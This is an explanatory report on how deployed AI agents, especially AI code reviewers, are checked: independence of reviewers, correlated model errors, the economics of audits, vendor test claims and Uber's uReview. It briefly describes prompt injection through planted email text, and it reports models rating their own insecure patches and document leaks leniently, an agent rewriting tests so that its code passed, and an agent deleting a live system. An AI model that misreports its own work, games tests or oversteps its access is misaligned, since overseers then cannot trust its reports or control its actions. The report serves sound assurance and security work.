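# Third-party governance, verification and security for deployed AI agents

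## What is checked in a deployed agent, and who can check it

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out tasks through software tools, with limited human direction. Companies use agents to handle correspondence, orders and code, and someone has to check whether the agents do what the companies want. The company that sells an agent or the company that uses it can do the checking, or either can hire another firm. Many of the published arguments for hiring another firm come from firms that sell this service.

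A hypothetical online furniture shop uses an agent that reads customers' emails, changes their orders and, when someone reports a fault on the website, writes a small fix to the site's code. The shop bought the agent from a software company, which built it around a model from an AI laboratory. Both companies are suppliers, meaning they make or sell the agent or the model inside it. The shop is the deployer, which uses the agent and is responsible for the results. An outside checker is a firm, neither supplier nor deployer, that reviews, tests, monitors or certifies the agent. An in-house control is a check that the shop builds and runs with its own staff.

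### Five jobs

*Code review.* Suppose a customer complains that a discount fails at checkout, and the agent rewrites four lines of the site's code. Before the change goes live, a person or a program should check whether it fixes the fault, breaks something else or lets people claim the discount twice. The reviewer is often another language model. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes Kleene, a reviewer that the company GA technologies built for its own developers. One part of Kleene works from the source code alone, another consults outside sources, and another applies the company's own rules. Each part drops a comment unless it judges that the issue could become a fault or a later burden, that it affects others who write the same pattern, and that the grounds would persuade the developer.

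*Testing before release.* Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that software matches its specification, from validation, which shows that it meets its users' needs in the setting where they use it. An agent could apply the shop's written refund rule perfectly and still anger customers whose tables arrived broken. Agents are hard to test because a mistake may appear only after several steps. Singapore's government framework for agents, which the law firm Stephenson Harwood summarises in *Launch of New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, therefore calls for testing the entire workflow and then releasing the agent gradually to limited groups of users. In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, doubts that outsiders can test a whole workflow well unless the client has built the means for repeatable tests. Otherwise, Brown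 says, an external auditor may have to test small components and infer the safety of the whole.

*Monitoring for drift.* Agent drift is a change in an agent's behaviour over time that its deployer did not intend. It may happen because the laboratory replaces the model, or because the software company changes the harness, the software around the model that sets its instructions, memory, tools and defaults. The shop may notice in June that refunds have doubled since the agent passed its tests in March, even though the shop changed nothing itself. It is hard to say how often this happens. *Agent Drift* (2026) projects a 42 percent fall in task success, but the projection is based on a simulation, not on deployed agents.

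*Security.* Anyone can email the shop, so anyone can attempt a prompt injection, which is text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow an attacker's instructions. A message about a late sofa might contain a hidden instruction to send the next ten orders to a new address. Red teaming means trying such attacks before a real attacker does. The shop can also route the agent's calls to models and tools through a gateway, software that logs, allows or refuses each call. Someone must also secure the agent's passwords and the outside software it depends on.

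A *governance* check covers who approved the agent, what it may do without asking, and what record it leaves. According to Computer Weekly, the Singapore framework recommends limiting an agent's autonomy and its access to data and tools, and setting points at which a human must approve. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) reports that a May 2026 update added guidance on agents' identities and on controlling changes.

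*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades records as evidence by who could have altered them unnoticed. The agent's own account ranks lowest, followed by the provider's ordinary logs, then signed records whose fingerprints an outside witness holds. Records made inside hardware that can attest which program produced them rank highest. It also recommends that each record state what it covers, since even a sound record can be incomplete.

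The shop does not have to give all five jobs to the same party. It might buy a red-team test once a year and approve refunds itself.

### Four kinds of independence

People mean different things when they call a checker "independent". NASA's headquarters, writing about Space Shuttle software in 1992, required an organisation that was "neither the developer nor the acquirer". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) counts as a third party anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which could include someone at the same company. It helps to separate four things that a checker may share with what it checks.

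**Context** is the easiest to change. A model that has just written some code still has the whole conversation in its context, including its reasons for thinking the code correct, and a fresh session removes these. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation script, then had the same model look for them. Song scored each review on a measure that combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6 percent, compared with 27.1 percent for a single review in the original session and 21.7 percent for a second review in that session. The difference between the fresh review and the single review in the original session could be due to chance. Even the fresh review found only 27 percent of the errors.

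**Model** matters because two copies of one model may miss the same errors. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), a model reviewing its own answers caught the most errors but also rejected 35 percent of the correct answers, and accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but produced the only significant gain in accuracy. But in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), Codex GPT-5.5 did benefit from reviewing its own draft code. Claude Opus 4.7 did not, possibly because it had already done more checking while writing.

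Ghanem and Al-Bander put the point about blind spots into a formula. Let *p* be the chance that either of two reviewers misses a fault, and let *ρ* measure how far their misses coincide, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The chance that both miss it is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

Two reviewers that each miss one fault in ten will both miss one in a hundred if their errors are unrelated, and one in ten if their errors are identical. Real models fall in between. One cited panel of nine language-model judges from seven families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation *ρ* of about 0.44 between their errors. At that value both reviewers miss about five faults in a hundred, so adding the second halves the misses, whereas an unrelated one would cut them tenfold. The figure is only a rough guide because those judges were scoring text, not auditing agents.

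**Organisation** concerns who gives the checker orders. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a review of the Shuttle programme, describes checkers both inside and outside the developer's company. IBM's developers and its own checkers reported to different parts of the company, and NASA also hired two contractors to examine the software. Inside checkers already know the system and cost less, but they face pressure from colleagues and share the company's habits of thought. However, the US Air Force told the reviewers that the further a checking team was from the developers, the later its findings arrived.

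**Income** is the hardest to separate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution for the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that 29 percent of audits under this system falsely reported readings below the legal limit. For half of 473 plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, had an independent agency re-measure a sample and, in the second year, tied pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80 percent, and the plants cut their emissions. The experiment tested these changes as a package, so it cannot show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

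A checker can have any of these without the rest, as four arrangements for the furniture shop show.

| Who checks the agent | Separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own model, in a new session | Context | Model, organisation, income |
| The shop's engineers, using another laboratory's model | Context, model | Organisation and income, with the shop |
| A firm the shop hires, using the agent's model | Context, organisation | Model; income from the shop |
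| A firm an insurer picks and pays a flat fee, using the agent's model | Context, organisation, income | Model |

Ghanem and Al-Bander rate an audit by its weakest point, so they would give the last two arrangements the lowest grade if the firm also used the agent's tools and safeguards. In their numerical model, an outside firm using the agent's model family surfaces about 9 percent of the prompt injections the agent missed, compared with 52 percent for an internal team whose tools share nothing with the agent. These figures are illustrative and don't come from real audits. They follow from values the two researchers chose, including a 60 percent chance that an internal team reports what it finds.

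Whether the shop's payment biases a test report depends on who will read it. A shop that pays testers to learn where its agent fails has no reason to want a flattering report, unless the manager who bought the agent also commissions the test. If the same report goes to an insurer or to customers, the shop wants a pass, as the Gujarat plants did. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes safeguards from finance for auditors of AI companies: public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods before staff move between auditor and client, and limits on selling the client other services.

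### Reasons to buy and reasons to build

The first argument for buying outside monitoring is independence. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration argued in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that organisations may judge themselves more forgivingly than outsiders would. Advocates add that a firm watching fifty shops' agents can spot a new trick at one and look for it at the other forty-nine. They also note that an outside firm can watch agents from several suppliers, while each supplier's own monitoring may cover only its own product.

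Kim and colleagues note that many organisations lack the capacity to design their own assurance. British firms that sell assurance also report trouble finding qualified people, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

The remaining reason to buy is that an insurer or a regulator may give little weight to a shop's opinion of its own agent. Assurance, in the accounting sense, is a reasoned and documented judgement that a system meets stated criteria, addressed to someone who relies on it. A certificate such as AIUC-1, which joins certification of agents to insurance, is meant to carry more weight than the shop's own opinion. Dave Garland, an investor in property technology, is wary of such certificates. In *The Missing Layer*, published by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, he asks of any validation, "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?"

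The first argument for building checks in-house is that the shop's staff know the business. They know that a customer who writes "cancel it" about a delivery slot seldom means the order. They can also read the emails and the code without sending either to another company, whereas an outside checker may never get the data it needs. However, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) observes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, so the shop's engineers may have no more access to the laboratory's model than an outsider does.

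Building the checks in-house also means the shop doesn't have to rely on another vendor, which could raise its prices, be sold or be hacked. Per-check fees also add up when an agent makes thousands of changes. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer of the Mount Sinai health system in New York, told Fathom that using external auditors for every application would be unworkable, but that it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions.

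The deployer remains responsible whoever tests the agent. If a shop's agent sends a hundred sofas to a thief, customers will complain to the shop. People cite this as a reason for the shop to build its own checks, since it should understand what it will have to answer for. It is an equally good reason to buy checks from an outsider if the outsider's are better. A company can also seek some separation between developers and checkers internally, as banks have long done by having staff outside the development team validate their models.

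### The economics of a check

Economists call a service a credence good when the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs; car repair is the usual example. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller can cheat: doing too little, doing more than the problem requires, or charging for work never done. A red-team firm could run a stock list of attacks and stop, sell round-the-clock monitoring for an agent that only drafts replies, or bill for tests it skipped. A car owner at least learns whether the car starts, but a business can't tell from a clean security report whether the testers tried for a month or an afternoon.

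The two main remedies are for the buyer to insist on seeing what the seller did, as when a driver asks the mechanic for the old part, or for the law to make the seller liable for doing too little. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, either remedy lets market prices keep sellers honest, provided that customers are alike and that it is cheaper to have the same expert diagnose and repair. For agents, the equivalent of the old part might be a full log of the attacks the testers tried. Fathom describes liability as almost entirely unresolved when an agent passes an evaluation and later causes harm. Buyers also don't always want quality. In Gujarat, an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that some plants were paying for the report alone.

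Contracts also cannot anticipate everything that will matter. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), describes a hypothetical power plant built beside a coal mine. Their contract fixes the quantity, quality and price of the coal but cannot list every impurity. Ten years later, the ash content turns out to matter. The mine may be within its rights to deliver ashy coal, and it can charge a high price to switch to cleaner coal because the plant has no other mine nearby. If the plant had bought the mine, it would have the right to decide whatever the contract left out. But the mine's manager would then be an employee, with less reason to think up improvements because the owner could veto them or profit from them.

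Suppose a shop hires an outside firm to monitor its AI agent, under a contract that covers wrong refunds and leaked data. After a model update, the agent starts promising delivery dates that the warehouse cannot meet. The firm can demand a high price for a new test, because the contract does not mention delivery dates and all the agent's traffic runs through the firm's gateway. If the shop owned the monitor, it could have told its engineers to add the test that afternoon. But the outside firm has more reason to keep improving its tools, since it can sell each improvement to every client. Owning the monitor also helps little if only one engineer understands it, because that engineer can then demand better terms from the shop, as an irreplaceable mine manager can from the mine's owner in Hart's account.

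Controlling the mine does a coal buyer no harm, but a shop that controls the checks on its agent can make them less independent. If the shop decides whatever the contract doesn't cover, it can decide, for example, that nobody will check the agent's delivery promises until after Christmas. The National Academies made checkers' freedom to choose what they examine a condition of their independence from management. If the shop grants an outside firm that freedom, it pays for tests it did not choose and may be unable to judge. If it keeps the choice, its insurer has reason to ask what it preferred not to test.

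## Code written by agents: should a separate company review it?

On 16 June 2026 SpaceX, which makes the Grok language models, agreed to buy the start-up Cursor for $60 billion in stock. Cursor sells a tool that writes code and another, Bugbot, that reviews code. The two companies had worked together on coding models since April, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (2026). At the end of November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

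The day after the June announcement, CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, replied with *The more AI writes the code, the more review needs independence* (Xu and Ye, 2026). Xu and Ye compared using one AI system to both write and review code to grading your own homework. They wrote that Bugbot runs by default on Composer 2.5, from the model family that Cursor uses to write code, so it may repeat an oversight instead of catching it. They cited a study in which models failed to correct 64.5 percent of their own errors, and another in which generated code passed 9 to 17 percentage points more often when models of the same family tested it. They also pointed to financial auditing, where US law made companies separate their outside auditor from the people who prepare the accounts after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. They saw the same principle in SOC 2, the accounting profession's framework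 for reports on a service company's controls.

Qodo also sells code review, but its *Why AI Self-Review Fails* focuses more on what the reviewer can see. A coding tool has to answer in seconds, so it looks at little beyond the current file and project. A review tool can take the time to read the company's other projects, the last 50 changes to the same files and the team's own rules. At the software company Intuit, for example, a change to one shared library can break dozens of services. Qodo says this wider context makes its reviews independent "even when the same model powers both tools".

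Both companies stand to gain if customers stop letting coding tools review their own output, and some of the evidence they cite doesn't show that customers should stop. Qodo cites an analysis of 211 million lines of code that found an eightfold rise in duplication. Qodo blames self-review but gives no figures for code that a separate system reviewed. It also cites research in which language models preferred text by other language models to text by people. Another company's reviewer could have the same preference if it also ran on a language model. A reviewer that can read more of the customer's code has a real advantage, but a coding company could offer one too, and customers could build their own, since Uber has already built its own code reviewer.

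Code review is only loosely comparable to auditing. An auditor's report protects investors who can't inspect the books, whereas a code reviewer's comments go to the team that pays for them. Xu and Ye state the SOC 2 principle as a rule that whoever writes a change must not also approve it. Approval by a colleague could satisfy that rule.

### How a model judges its own work

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models rate their own work too leniently. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which sells a coding agent. The researchers asked models to rate a patch (a small change to a program) and varied where it appeared in the conversation. In the baseline, the user's first message contained the patch. In a second version, the patch appeared as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In a third, the model wrote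 the patch and rated it in a single reply.

The researchers also varied who had written the patch. If a model gave high marks to any patch presented as its own reply, the layout of the conversation would explain the result. If it gave high marks only to patches it had actually written, it would have to be somehow recognising its own work.

The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In one task, the models fixed real bugs from open-source projects, and the projects' tests showed which patches worked. In another, the researchers hid comments in the code that looked like a maintainer's instructions to do something insecure. They kept only the patches in which the model had followed those instructions, then asked whether each was safe to approve. Other tasks involved actions on a computer, such as responding to a scam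 email or forwarding confidential documents.

When a model rated patches in a new conversation, a working patch had a 99 percent chance of getting a higher rating than a broken one. That chance fell to 92 percent when the patch was presented as the model's previous reply, and to 89 percent when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The ratings rose mainly for broken patches. In one of the security tests, a model was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the patch was presented as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

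The bias was strongest when a model judged what it had just produced. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same layouts, the figure stayed at 99 percent. Just telling a model that it had written a patch typically changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably reduce the bias. However, some models were also more lenient toward risky computer actions that the researchers had written for them.

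A company that tests a self-reviewing agent on old bugs will therefore tend to overrate it, because the agent didn't write those bugs. The size of the effect in practice is less clear. The experiment used short tasks, whereas a working agent may have been reasoning for hours before it reviews its code, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

The researchers' remedy is to copy the work into a new conversation and ask for the judgement there. This costs more because the model has to read the material again, but it doesn't require a second company. The same remedy may work for the "self-correction blind spot", the problem in the first study that Xu and Ye cited. According to Khullar and colleagues' description of that research, models correct errors from outside but miss identical ones in their own output. A tool such as Bugbot, which comments on a change after someone submits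 it, may already avoid much of the problem.

### A new session, another model or another company

A model that reviews its own code in a new session still has whatever gaps it had when it wrote the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors from the earlier experiment on fresh sessions and added reviewers from other companies. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the material. In the first of three runs, a new session of Claude found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85, compared with 64 for two new sessions of Claude.

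Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as one by each model, which weakens the case for using a second model. Where all the sessions worked, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, but on the ten pieces that were code, and not tutorials or scripts, Claude scored slightly higher on the measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The data are also weak, as Song admits. A program matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors without a human check, and Song could not compare the records of Claude's reviews with its original output.

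Review by a different model can make code worse. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, one model wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, and another could rewrite them but not run them. When Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed Codex GPT-5.5's solutions, the share that passed rose from 72 to 90 percent. When Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, the share fell from 91 to 83 percent, because Codex broke 13 working programs and repaired only 3. On these problems, no arrangement beat Claude working alone, which cost 23 cents a problem, compared with 44 cents when Codex wrote and Claude reviewed.

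Hiring another company does not guarantee a different model. Qodo says its tool may run on the same model as the customer's coding tool. Xu and Ye say CodeRabbit uses several models and can switch if one provider fails, but they don't name the models. A team that writes code with Claude and hires an outside reviewer might be paying for Claude in a new session, plus any instructions and background material the reviewer adds. If the team wants a different model, it needs to ask which one the reviewer uses and whether that can change without notice.

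Who owns a coding tool may affect its access to models more than the quality of those models' judgement. According to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026), Grok Build's terminal tool supports models from Anthropic and Google and several open-weight models. OpenAI had planned to cut off access to its models on 12 November, but extended access without announcing a new end date. A team that uses one of these models to write code and another to review it depends on rival companies continuing to supply SpaceX. Using an outside reviewer that buys models from several laboratories is one protection against losing access, although the reviewer could also be bought, as the testing firm Promptfoo was by OpenAI.

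### Do two reviewers miss the same bugs?

Ghanem and Al-Bander's formula gives the chance that two equally good reviewers both miss a fault. For reviewers of different quality, let *a* and *b* be the shares of bugs that each misses, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss a bug is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

The first term is the chance that both reviewers miss a bug if their misses are unrelated, and the second is the extra chance from shared blind spots. Suppose each reviewer misses 30 percent of bugs. Together they miss 9 percent if *r* is 0, 19.5 percent if *r* is 0.5 and 30 percent if *r* is 1, because the second reviewer then catches nothing the first missed.

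Song's counts for Claude and GPT-5.4 imply a correlation (*r*) of about 0.31. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured the correlation in a different task, in which models chose the better of two answers. The table applies the measured values to two reviewers that each miss 30 percent of bugs.

| Pair of reviewers | *r* | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| A leading model and a small open-weight model (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.07 | 10.5% |
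| Claude in a new session and GPT-5.4 (from Song's counts) | 0.31 | 15.5% |
| Two Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.40 | 17.4% |
| Leading models from different companies (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.42 | 17.8% |
| Two of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 20.8% |

In these data, switching to another company's leading model had no advantage over using a second model from the same company. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three competing companies, all made the same mistake almost eight times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. The correlation barely changed when the researchers adjusted for question difficulty.

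Unlike Hossain and colleagues, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, or built on the same architecture, shared more errors. Both studies found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Neither study measured code review, so the percentages in the table only illustrate how much *r* can matter.

The small open-weight models' errors were the most independent, but these models also made far more errors. If the second reviewer misses half of all bugs instead of 30 percent, and *r* is 0.07, the pair misses 16.6 percent, about the same as two leading models. A cheap, weak reviewer can therefore be worth adding if it makes different mistakes. In Song's experiment, however, the lightest outside model scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

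For current models, wrongly rejecting correct code may be a bigger problem than missing bugs. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve models reviewed matching pairs of correct and faulty circuit designs. All but one missed at most 3.5 percent of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2 and 59 percent of the correct ones. Those designs were probably much easier to judge than Song's material, where reviewers missed most of the errors.

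Adding a second reviewer causes more false alarms if either reviewer can block a change. Two reviewers that each reject 20 percent of correct changes will block 36 percent of them if their errors are unrelated, and 29 percent if the correlation between their errors (*r*) is 0.42. Reviewers whose errors are less correlated therefore catch more bugs together, but they also waste more of the programmers' time.

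### Comparing the tools on sale

The sellers' own tests contradict one another on which code review tools find the most bugs. The review company Greptile (2025) ran five tools on 50 real bugs from five open-source projects. Its own tool came first or tied for first at every level of severity. On critical bugs, Greptile and Bugbot each found 58 percent, while CodeRabbit found 33 percent. Signal65's *Evaluating AI Code Review Tools* (2026), which carries CodeRabbit's name, ranks CodeRabbit first and reports that 96 percent of the bugs CodeRabbit flagged were real. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites a third test, by Martian, in which CodeRabbit had the best overall score but only about 49 percent of its reports were correct.

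The tests can disagree this much because they count different things. A remark about a missing comment may be correct without being a bug, and a test based on known bugs may count a newly discovered one as a false alarm. One of AIMultiple's measures is the number of bugs each tool reported per change, across 309 changes, so a tool scores higher by reporting more bugs, whether or not they are real.

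Osmani's favourite evidence is a trial reported in *Best AI Code Reviewer in 2026?*, in which a small software team ran CodeRabbit, Greptile, Bugbot and Sentry's Seer on 146 changes over three and a half weeks. v.j.k., who analysed the data for the team, works for Sentry and says so at the start, although Osmani describes the trial as not coming from a vendor. The tools flagged 617 places in the code, of which 576 (93 percent) were flagged by only one tool and none by all four.

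This suggests that a second tool would add a lot, but it overstates how independent the tools are. Two tools can describe the same bug but point to different lines. Many of CodeRabbit's comments concerned style and documentation, which the other tools mostly didn't comment on. The number that matters for the formula is how many bugs all four tools missed, and nobody knows it.

The trial gives no sign that a coding company's own reviewer is worse. The team rejected 4.8 percent of Bugbot's comments, compared with 2.3 percent of CodeRabbit's and a higher share of Seer's. It dropped Bugbot because Cursor sold it only with its code editor, which some programmers didn't use. But v.j.k. doesn't say which tools wrote the code, so the trial can't show how well Bugbot reviews code that Cursor wrote.

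Osmani recommends two reviewers that are built differently for risky code, and one reviewer plus real tests for someone working alone. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus goes further and proposes that an independent agent replace compulsory human review for routine changes. He notes that programmers at large companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their time reviewing, and that people given large amounts of plausible code tend to approve it without careful scrutiny. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes and for those where a named person must answer for the result. His argument depends on the reviewing agent catching what the writing agent missed, and he lists failures that agents share as a subject for further research.

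### When the model's maker checks the code

Anthropic released Claude Code Security on 20 February 2026 as a limited preview for business customers. *AI-Driven Code Analysis*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that conventional scanners compare code with a list of known dangerous patterns. Claude Code Security instead tries to trace how the parts of a program interact and how data moves between them. It rechecks each finding to remove false alarms, rates the problem's severity and its own confidence in the finding, and suggests a repair that a person must approve. Developers using the Claude Opus 4.6 model reportedly found more than 500 vulnerabilities in open-source software that experts had missed, some for decades.

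Investors took this as a threat to the whole security industry. JFrog, which manages the software components that companies use, lost almost a quarter of its value that day, and CrowdStrike lost 7 percent, according to Forrester's *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*. CSIS reports that CrowdStrike, Datadog and Zscaler each fell about 11 percent the following Monday. Some security companies had regained part of their losses by Tuesday's close, as SecurityWeek reported in *Claude’s New AI Vulnerability Scanner Sends Cybersecurity Shares Plunging*.

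CSIS and Forrester both thought the market had overreacted. They agreed that the tool threatened companies that scan code before release, and CSIS named Veracode, Checkmarx, Snyk and Black Duck. The tool could also reduce the work of sorting through scanners' warnings by hand. But it doesn't monitor running computers for intruders, as CrowdStrike's products do, or control who can log in, as Okta's do. It also can't easily determine whether an attacker could exploit a flaw in the live system, because much depends on settings and passwords that aren't in the code.

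Forrester, which sells advice to security managers, gave a recent example of a problem such a scanner would not detect. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, the *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had caused a 13-hour outage by deleting and rebuilding a live system. Amazon blamed a user who had given the agent too much access. Reviewing the source code before release would not have prevented the outage, because the damage came from an action the agent took.

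Forrester's main concern was bundling. A company that already pays for a coding agent may drop its separate scanner if the agent includes one that is good enough, even if the separate one is better. Microsoft won security customers this way, adding products to licences that companies already had.

Bundling doesn't always make the model maker's review cheap, however. freeCodeCamp puts the average price of Claude Code Review, a separate Anthropic product launched in March, at $15 to $25 per review, so reviewing 20 changes a month from one programmer would cost $300 to $500. It puts CodeRabbit's at $24 to $30 per programmer per month. These figures don't account for any difference in quality.

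Claude Code Security raises the same question that Xu and Ye raised about Cursor, since Anthropic's models may now write the code, find the flaws and suggest the repairs. CSIS warns that code-reading tools are open to prompt injection. A hidden comment that misleads the model writing a patch may also mislead the same model when it reviews the patch, even in a new session. In that case, a reviewer that runs on another model, or a conventional scanner that doesn't follow instructions, would be more useful than a second review by Claude.

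### Proofs and specifications

Formal verification makes the reviewer's identity less important. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. A person or a model then writes a proof that the program meets the specification. A program called a proof checker tests every step of the proof against fixed rules and rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. The model that wrote the code can therefore also write the proof. Users don't have to trust the model, only the checker and its description of how the programming language and the computer behave.

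Writing such proofs by hand takes experts a long time, so models that can write them could make formal verification practical for more software. But a proof covers only the properties in its specification. For example, a proof might show that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. That is a stronger guarantee than successful tests on some of those inputs, but it doesn't show that the program gives the right answers.

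The furniture shop would face the same limit. Suppose its agent repairs the checkout and proves that applying a discount code never takes more than 20 percent off the price. The proof can be valid even if customers can apply the code twice and get 36 percent off. If the agent also wrote the specification, it may have made the same mistake in both the specification and the code, and the checker would not detect it. Ordinary tests have this weakness too. freeCodeCamp's handbook describes an agent that broke a team's rules for organising its code but passed every test, because it had written new tests to match.

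The shop therefore still needs someone to read the specification, although that may take much less time than reading the code. An outside firm could help turn the shop's wishes into precise statements and look for missing cases. But Osmani points out that a model reviewing code rarely notices a requirement that nobody wrote down. An outside firm also may not know that the shop allows only one discount per order unless the staff tell it.

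## Uber's in-house code reviewer

Uber buys coding agents from several suppliers but built its own system, uReview, to review the code. uReview uses language models to comment on a change before a colleague decides whether to approve it. Uber has almost 3,000 technology staff, according to *How Uber uses AI for development* (Orosz, 2026), an article in the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. Orosz worked at Uber until 2020. Medisetty (2026), an Uber engineer, wrote in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that by August 2026 Uber attributed more than 70 percent of its code changes to agents and uReview covered all changes.

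### How uReview works

Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond (2025) describe Uber's in-house code reviewer in *uReview*, a post on the company's engineering blog. When someone submits a change, uReview first excludes files that seldom need comments, such as settings, machine-generated code and experiments. It then gives a language model the code from each remaining file, along with nearby functions, definitions and imports.

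Three assistants, each with its own instructions, then write comments. One looks for bugs and badly handled errors, a second checks the code against Uber's own rules, and the third looks for security flaws.

Most of the design effort went into removing comments. A model that reviews code in one step invents problems and raises real ones that don't matter, such as slow code where speed is irrelevant. uReview therefore asks a model to grade each comment and drops those that score below a threshold, which varies with the assistant, the programming language and the kind of problem. It then merges comments that make the same point and drops kinds of comment that engineers have rarely found useful. The rest appear beside the code, typically within four minutes.

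Uber chose the models by testing combinations on code changes whose faults people had already marked. In 2025 the best pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to write the comments and OpenAI's o4-mini to grade them. The grader could reject Claude's bad comments but could not report bugs that Claude had missed, so this was not the kind of second review Song tested. That limitation matters if Claude also wrote the code. *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?* (Orosz, 2026) reports that use of Anthropic's Claude Code at Uber had reached 63 percent by February 2026. Uber has since changed uReview's models.

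Engineers can mark each comment "Useful" or "Not Useful" and add a note. Uber uses these reactions to adjust the instructions, thresholds and filters. In the talk *Building uReview, Uber’s Multi-Agent Code Review Engine*, Bond and Ketkar (2026) said that the team now also classifies written replies as positive or negative and records the steps a reviewing agent takes. Uber's teams can add their own rules, see how colleagues respond, and rewrite the rules that colleagues dislike.

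This feedback makes uReview better at producing comments that engineers welcome, which are not always the comments they need. Engineers disliked remarks about style and minor performance gains, and they probably lost little when Uber suppressed those remarks. But if engineers kept dismissing warnings about a rare and expensive fault, the same filter could hide those warnings too.

### What the figures measure

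Uber has published more about its reviewer than most companies have. The main figures from 2025 each depend on how Uber measured them.

| Result | Figure | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Comments rated useful | 75% | Ratings from engineers who chose to give one |
| uReview comments acted on | 65% | Five new reviews of the finished change, none of which repeats the comment |
| Human comments acted on | 51% | Internal audits counting comments that the code's author considered bugs and fixed in the same change |
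| Time saved per week | 1,500 hours | An estimated 10 minutes of a second human reviewer's time for each of 10,000 changes |

The post gives Uber's total volume as about 65,000 changes a week in one place and 65,000 a month in another. The monthly figure fits better with the 10,000 a week that uReview processed after excluding settings files. Bond and Ketkar reported that by 2026 uReview was making about 25,000 comments a week. Engineers acted on about 67 percent of all comments and almost three quarters of comments about severe problems. Only about 10 percent of comments received any feedback, so a usefulness rating may reflect the views of a small and unusual group.

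The test for whether someone acted on a comment can count some false alarms as successes. Let *q* be the chance that a new review of unchanged code repeats a particular comment. If the engineer ignores the comment, the chance that all five new reviews omit it, so that Uber counts it as acted on, is

(1 − *q*)⁵.

This happens only 3 percent of the time if *q* is 0.5, but 33 percent of the time if *q* is 0.2. Uber says five reviews were enough to make such errors very rare, which is plausible for obvious bugs. It is less plausible for hallucinated problems, which the model may flag once and not again.

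The comparison with human reviewers also doesn't show that uReview is better. The human figure leaves out comments that the code's author didn't consider bugs, and people also use reviews to ask questions and discuss design. Roy Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that uReview could not assess a system's design, because it had access only to the code.

The time saving is also hypothetical, since it assumes that Uber would otherwise have paid a second person to look for the same problems. Engineers' wait for a first review, presumably by a person, rose from three hours in 2024 to nine in 2026. But changes became larger and more numerous over that period, so the wait might have been longer without uReview.

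The ratings and the share of comments acted on do not measure how many bugs uReview missed. A reviewer that found one obvious bug a month and overlooked everything else could score 100 percent on both. Uber does test for missed bugs, using past changes with known faults that it grades as easy, medium or hard, but this test can include only bugs that somebody eventually found. Medisetty reports that switching models improved the combined score for bugs found and false alarms avoided, at a much lower cost.

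Uber's accounts don't report whether fewer defects reached customers. Medisetty says Uber tracks how often engineers undo changes, among other signals for its agents, but gives no results. Uber introduced uReview one team at a time, so it could have compared teams that had it with teams still waiting, on both outages and undone changes.

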